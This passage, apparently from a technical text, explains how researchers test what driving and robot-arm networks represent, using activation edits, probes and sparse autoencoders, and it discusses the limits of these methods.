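Editing the channels only partly controlled where the network went. Mini and colleagues measured the probability of each correct move along the direct path to a target, averaged over the path and then over all the squares of small mazes. Editing one channel gave an average of 0.647, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. Placing real cheese on the target worked better than either, which suggests that the network has other ways of tracking cheese that the team did not find. Targets far from the route to the top-right corner were also harder to reach, so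 the network's tendency to head for that corner still affected its moves after editing.

### Blinding a CoinRun agent

In 2020, researchers used a different kind of edit on an agent that played CoinRun, the game with a coin at the end of each level. They estimated how much the activations in one hidden layer contributed to the agent's prediction of success, then grouped these contributions into patterns that matched coins, enemies and buzzsaws. To check these matches, they changed the network's weights by hand to stop it responding to one kind of object. The table shows how often each version failed because of each obstacle, as a percentage of 10,000 levels.

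| Agent | Buzzsaws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 |

The damage is almost entirely where the labels predicted it, and this is much better evidence than a map alone. Enemies can turn round, which may explain the 0.97. But when the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible in the game, the original agent lost 32.2 per cent of levels to them. The edited agent lost far fewer with the buzzsaws visible, so it must have had another way of detecting them.

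Agents trained on less varied levels were harder to understand. With 100,000 training levels, two researchers judged about 84 per cent of an agent's features interpretable on average, and the agents completed 99 per cent of new levels. With 100 training levels, the figures were about 20 per cent and 63 per cent. The judges could partly guess which agent they were looking at, and the researchers call the results illustrative. If the pattern holds for driving, a network trained on one short road may be especially likely to rely on a shortcut and especially hard to inspect. Failing to find a clear lane-offset feature in such a network would therefore be weak evidence about what it does use.

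### Editing features in robot policies

Vision-language-action models start out as models of images and text, and some of their units keep a meaning that can be put into words. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) looked at which words each unit's output favoured and found groups of units related to "fast", "slow" and "up". They point out that this doesn't prove a causal link with the robot's behaviour, so they tested for one by holding the units of a group at a fixed value while the policy OpenVLA controlled a simulated arm. The arm moved about 28 per cent further when they held the "fast" groups fixed than when they held the "slow" ones.

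In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) used linear probes and the smallest-change formula given above. They treated whether a feature can be read and whether it can be controlled as independent properties, and tested each. Across four policies, the probes recovered the position of the robot's hand well, explaining 81 to 100 per cent of its variation, but recovered the coming movements less accurately. On a real arm, the team tried to make π₀.₅ pick up a mug of coffee by its handle instead of its rim. It used the handle in 14 per cent of 50 runs without any change, 46 per cent with a reworded instruction and 74 per cent with the edit. The formula guarantees that the probe's reading reaches its target in every run, but the policy still didn't use the handle in 26 per cent of the edited runs, so a correct reading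 doesn't guarantee the matching behaviour.

A probe finds only the quantity that the tester thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large set of directions without labels, and rebuilds each list of activations from a few of them:

activations ≈ constant + sum of (strength × direction)

Each direction is called a feature, and the tester must work out what it represents. Ahmed and colleagues gave a feature a name, such as "move up next", only if the name was correct at least 90 per cent of the time when the feature fired. They then checked the name on new runs. To test whether a feature affects the policy's actions, they clamped it, or held it fixed, at 1.5 times its highest recorded strength while the policy controlled a simulated arm. The table gives the share of steps in which the policy commanded the arm to move in the direction shown.

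| Policy, feature clamped | Direction measured | No clamp | Clamped | Other features clamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, "up" | up | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| OpenVLA, "down" | down | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| π₀.₅, "+x" | +x | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| π₀.₅, "−x" | +x | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

On OpenVLA, 12 of 14 tests gave results like those in the first row, with shares rising from at most 0.25 to at least 0.92. Clamping any feature so strongly might disturb the arm, so the control column shows the effect of clamping unrelated features, which was small here.

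On π₀.₅ the effect was just as strong but in the wrong direction. Clamping the feature that predicted movement along +x almost stopped such movement. Ahmed and colleagues found the same reversal in probes fitted with labels, so they attribute it to the way π₀.₅ represents its decisions and not to a naming error. (The "−x" feature in the last row was too imprecise to earn its name under their rule.)

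Suppose a network calculates steering = 2p − q, and p and q both equal the correct angle in every ordinary frame. The activation q then predicts the steering perfectly, but raising q alone turns the wheel the other way. A tester who had only fitted a probe would not discover this reversal.

For a lane-following network, the predicted result of the closed-loop version of the edit doesn't depend on the gain. If the tester adds 0.2 m to the represented offset in every frame on a straight road, the car should settle 0.2 m to the right of the centre, where the represented offset is zero. The tester should add to the offset rather than clamp it. With the offset clamped at 0.2 m and the gains used earlier, the car would settle at an angle of 0.04 rad to the right and drive steadily out of its lane, because the represented offset would no longer change as the car moved.

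### Features in driving networks

*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published work to the lane-offset test. Its network plans a path from one front camera, the car's recent motion and a route command (left, right or straight). The researchers first combined images with different commands and motion histories to measure where the variation in the network's features came from. The image alone accounted for 14.3 per cent of the variation, and its interactions with the other inputs for 18.5 per cent. The remaining two thirds came from the command and motion history, independently of the image. A feature that seems to represent a bend in the road could therefore mostly reflect the command to turn.

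The team then edited images to turn green lights red or to add stop signs or pedestrians, and recorded which features changed. Separately, they raised each of the most responsive features and measured the planned braking. If these features carried the signal to stop, the ones that rose after the edit should also have caused braking when raised. The direction of a feature's change matched the direction of its effect on braking in 61 per cent of cases, compared with about half by chance, and the correlation was 0.172. Gagvani and colleagues call the alignment positive but moderate, but a feature's response to a red light is a poor guide to its effect on braking. They also tested only in open loop, so the edited plans were never used to drive a car.

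Motzkus and Bernhard used sparse autoencoders to look for misleading cues directly. They studied a network that scores possible paths separately for qualities such as progress, collisions and obeying traffic lights. They set one feature at a time to its average value and measured the change in each score. Features that responded to a car ahead affected the collision score, as they should, but also the traffic-light score. Motzkus and Bernhard think the network learned to treat a car close in front as a sign of a junction or a red light because they often occur together. This is the same kind of shortcut as the hedge. A tester could confirm it by editing the images to remove the car ahead at a red light and to add a car where there is no light.

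A feature can be active without supporting the network's decision. In one scene, a feature for yellow markings at left turns was highly active but counted against the path the network chose, which went straight.

Editing a model's activations can change how it describes a scene without showing how it would drive. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026), moving the activations along a probe's weights changed a model's description of a vehicle's lit blinker from left to right. Testing control requires measuring how an edit changes the steering commands.

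### Concepts on a real self-driving car

To build explanations into the planner, researchers at MIT and the self-driving company Motional inserted a Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) into the middle of an existing driving network. CW-Net converts the network's activations into named concepts, such as "close to cyclist", which the final part of the planner has to use to choose the car's path. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the team trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled examples and tested it in a robotaxi with a safety driver on a private track.

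Two cases from the tests show what the display adds to watching the car. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), an account by one of the Motional engineers, describes a car that kept stopping near a traffic cone. The safety driver blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after the team removed it. The display showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle that did not exist. This gave the engineers another explanation to investigate, though the display did not show what in the scene had triggered the response.

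In the other case, the car reliably stopped for a cyclist. The driver assumed that the planner was responding to the cyclist, but CW-Net showed that it was not. The planner had chosen a path that would have caused a collision, and a separate emergency system braked when the car got too close. This was a false pass, and more runs of the same kind would only have strengthened the driver's mistaken belief. After seeing CW-Net's explanation, the driver took more care around the cyclist.

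The planner in these tests was an earlier, experimental version with known gaps. Tomov reports that adding CW-Net changed driving performance by less than 1 per cent in benchmarks. The concepts determine what the wrapped planner does, but the original planner could reach the same decisions in another way, so a tester who wants to explain an existing network still has to edit that network.

### Limits of internal tests

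An edit can push activations to values that no real frame would produce, and the network's response then shows little about how it normally drives. In the last row of the π₀.₅ results, the clamp made every step go in the chosen direction, but the policy's success at its task fell from 100 per cent to zero. Small edits are safer, and a response that changes linearly with the size of the edit suggests that the network is still working normally. It is safer still to copy activations from a real frame in which the car is 0.5 m further left on the same stretch of road, much as Mini and colleagues copied them between mazes.

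A sparse autoencoder doesn't rebuild activations perfectly, and its errors can themselves lower a policy's success. The autoencoders that Ahmed and colleagues fitted to one OpenVLA task set missed about a fifth of the variation in the activations. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes a useful control that replaces the real activations with the rebuilt ones, changes nothing else, and measures the policy's success in closed loop. If success falls in this control, a drop after editing a feature can't be attributed to that edit alone.

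Redundant features cause the opposite error, where an edit seems to fail even though the network uses the quantity. Suppose a network stores the offset in two places and averages them. Raising one copy by 0.5 m changes the steering by −0.025 rad instead of −0.05. If later layers discard a copy that differs from the rest, the steering may not change at all. The maze network and the CoinRun agent both had redundant features like these. An edit that changes the steering as predicted is therefore stronger evidence than one with no effect. Before concluding that the network doesn't use its represented offset, the tester should search other layers and edit all the copies together.

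An explanation of the network that holds on daytime frames must also hold on the altered ones. Ahmed and colleagues tested OpenVLA's feature names on new starting positions and a new task, which guards against names that fit only the original runs. But a feature that marks the left-hand white line by day might respond to the edge of the headlight beam at night, while its name and its effect on the steering stay the same. The tester would find this by comparing the feature with the line's true position in the night frames. Mirrored, inverted and retextured frames need the same comparison, because each alteration can break a different link between the road and the network's representation of it.
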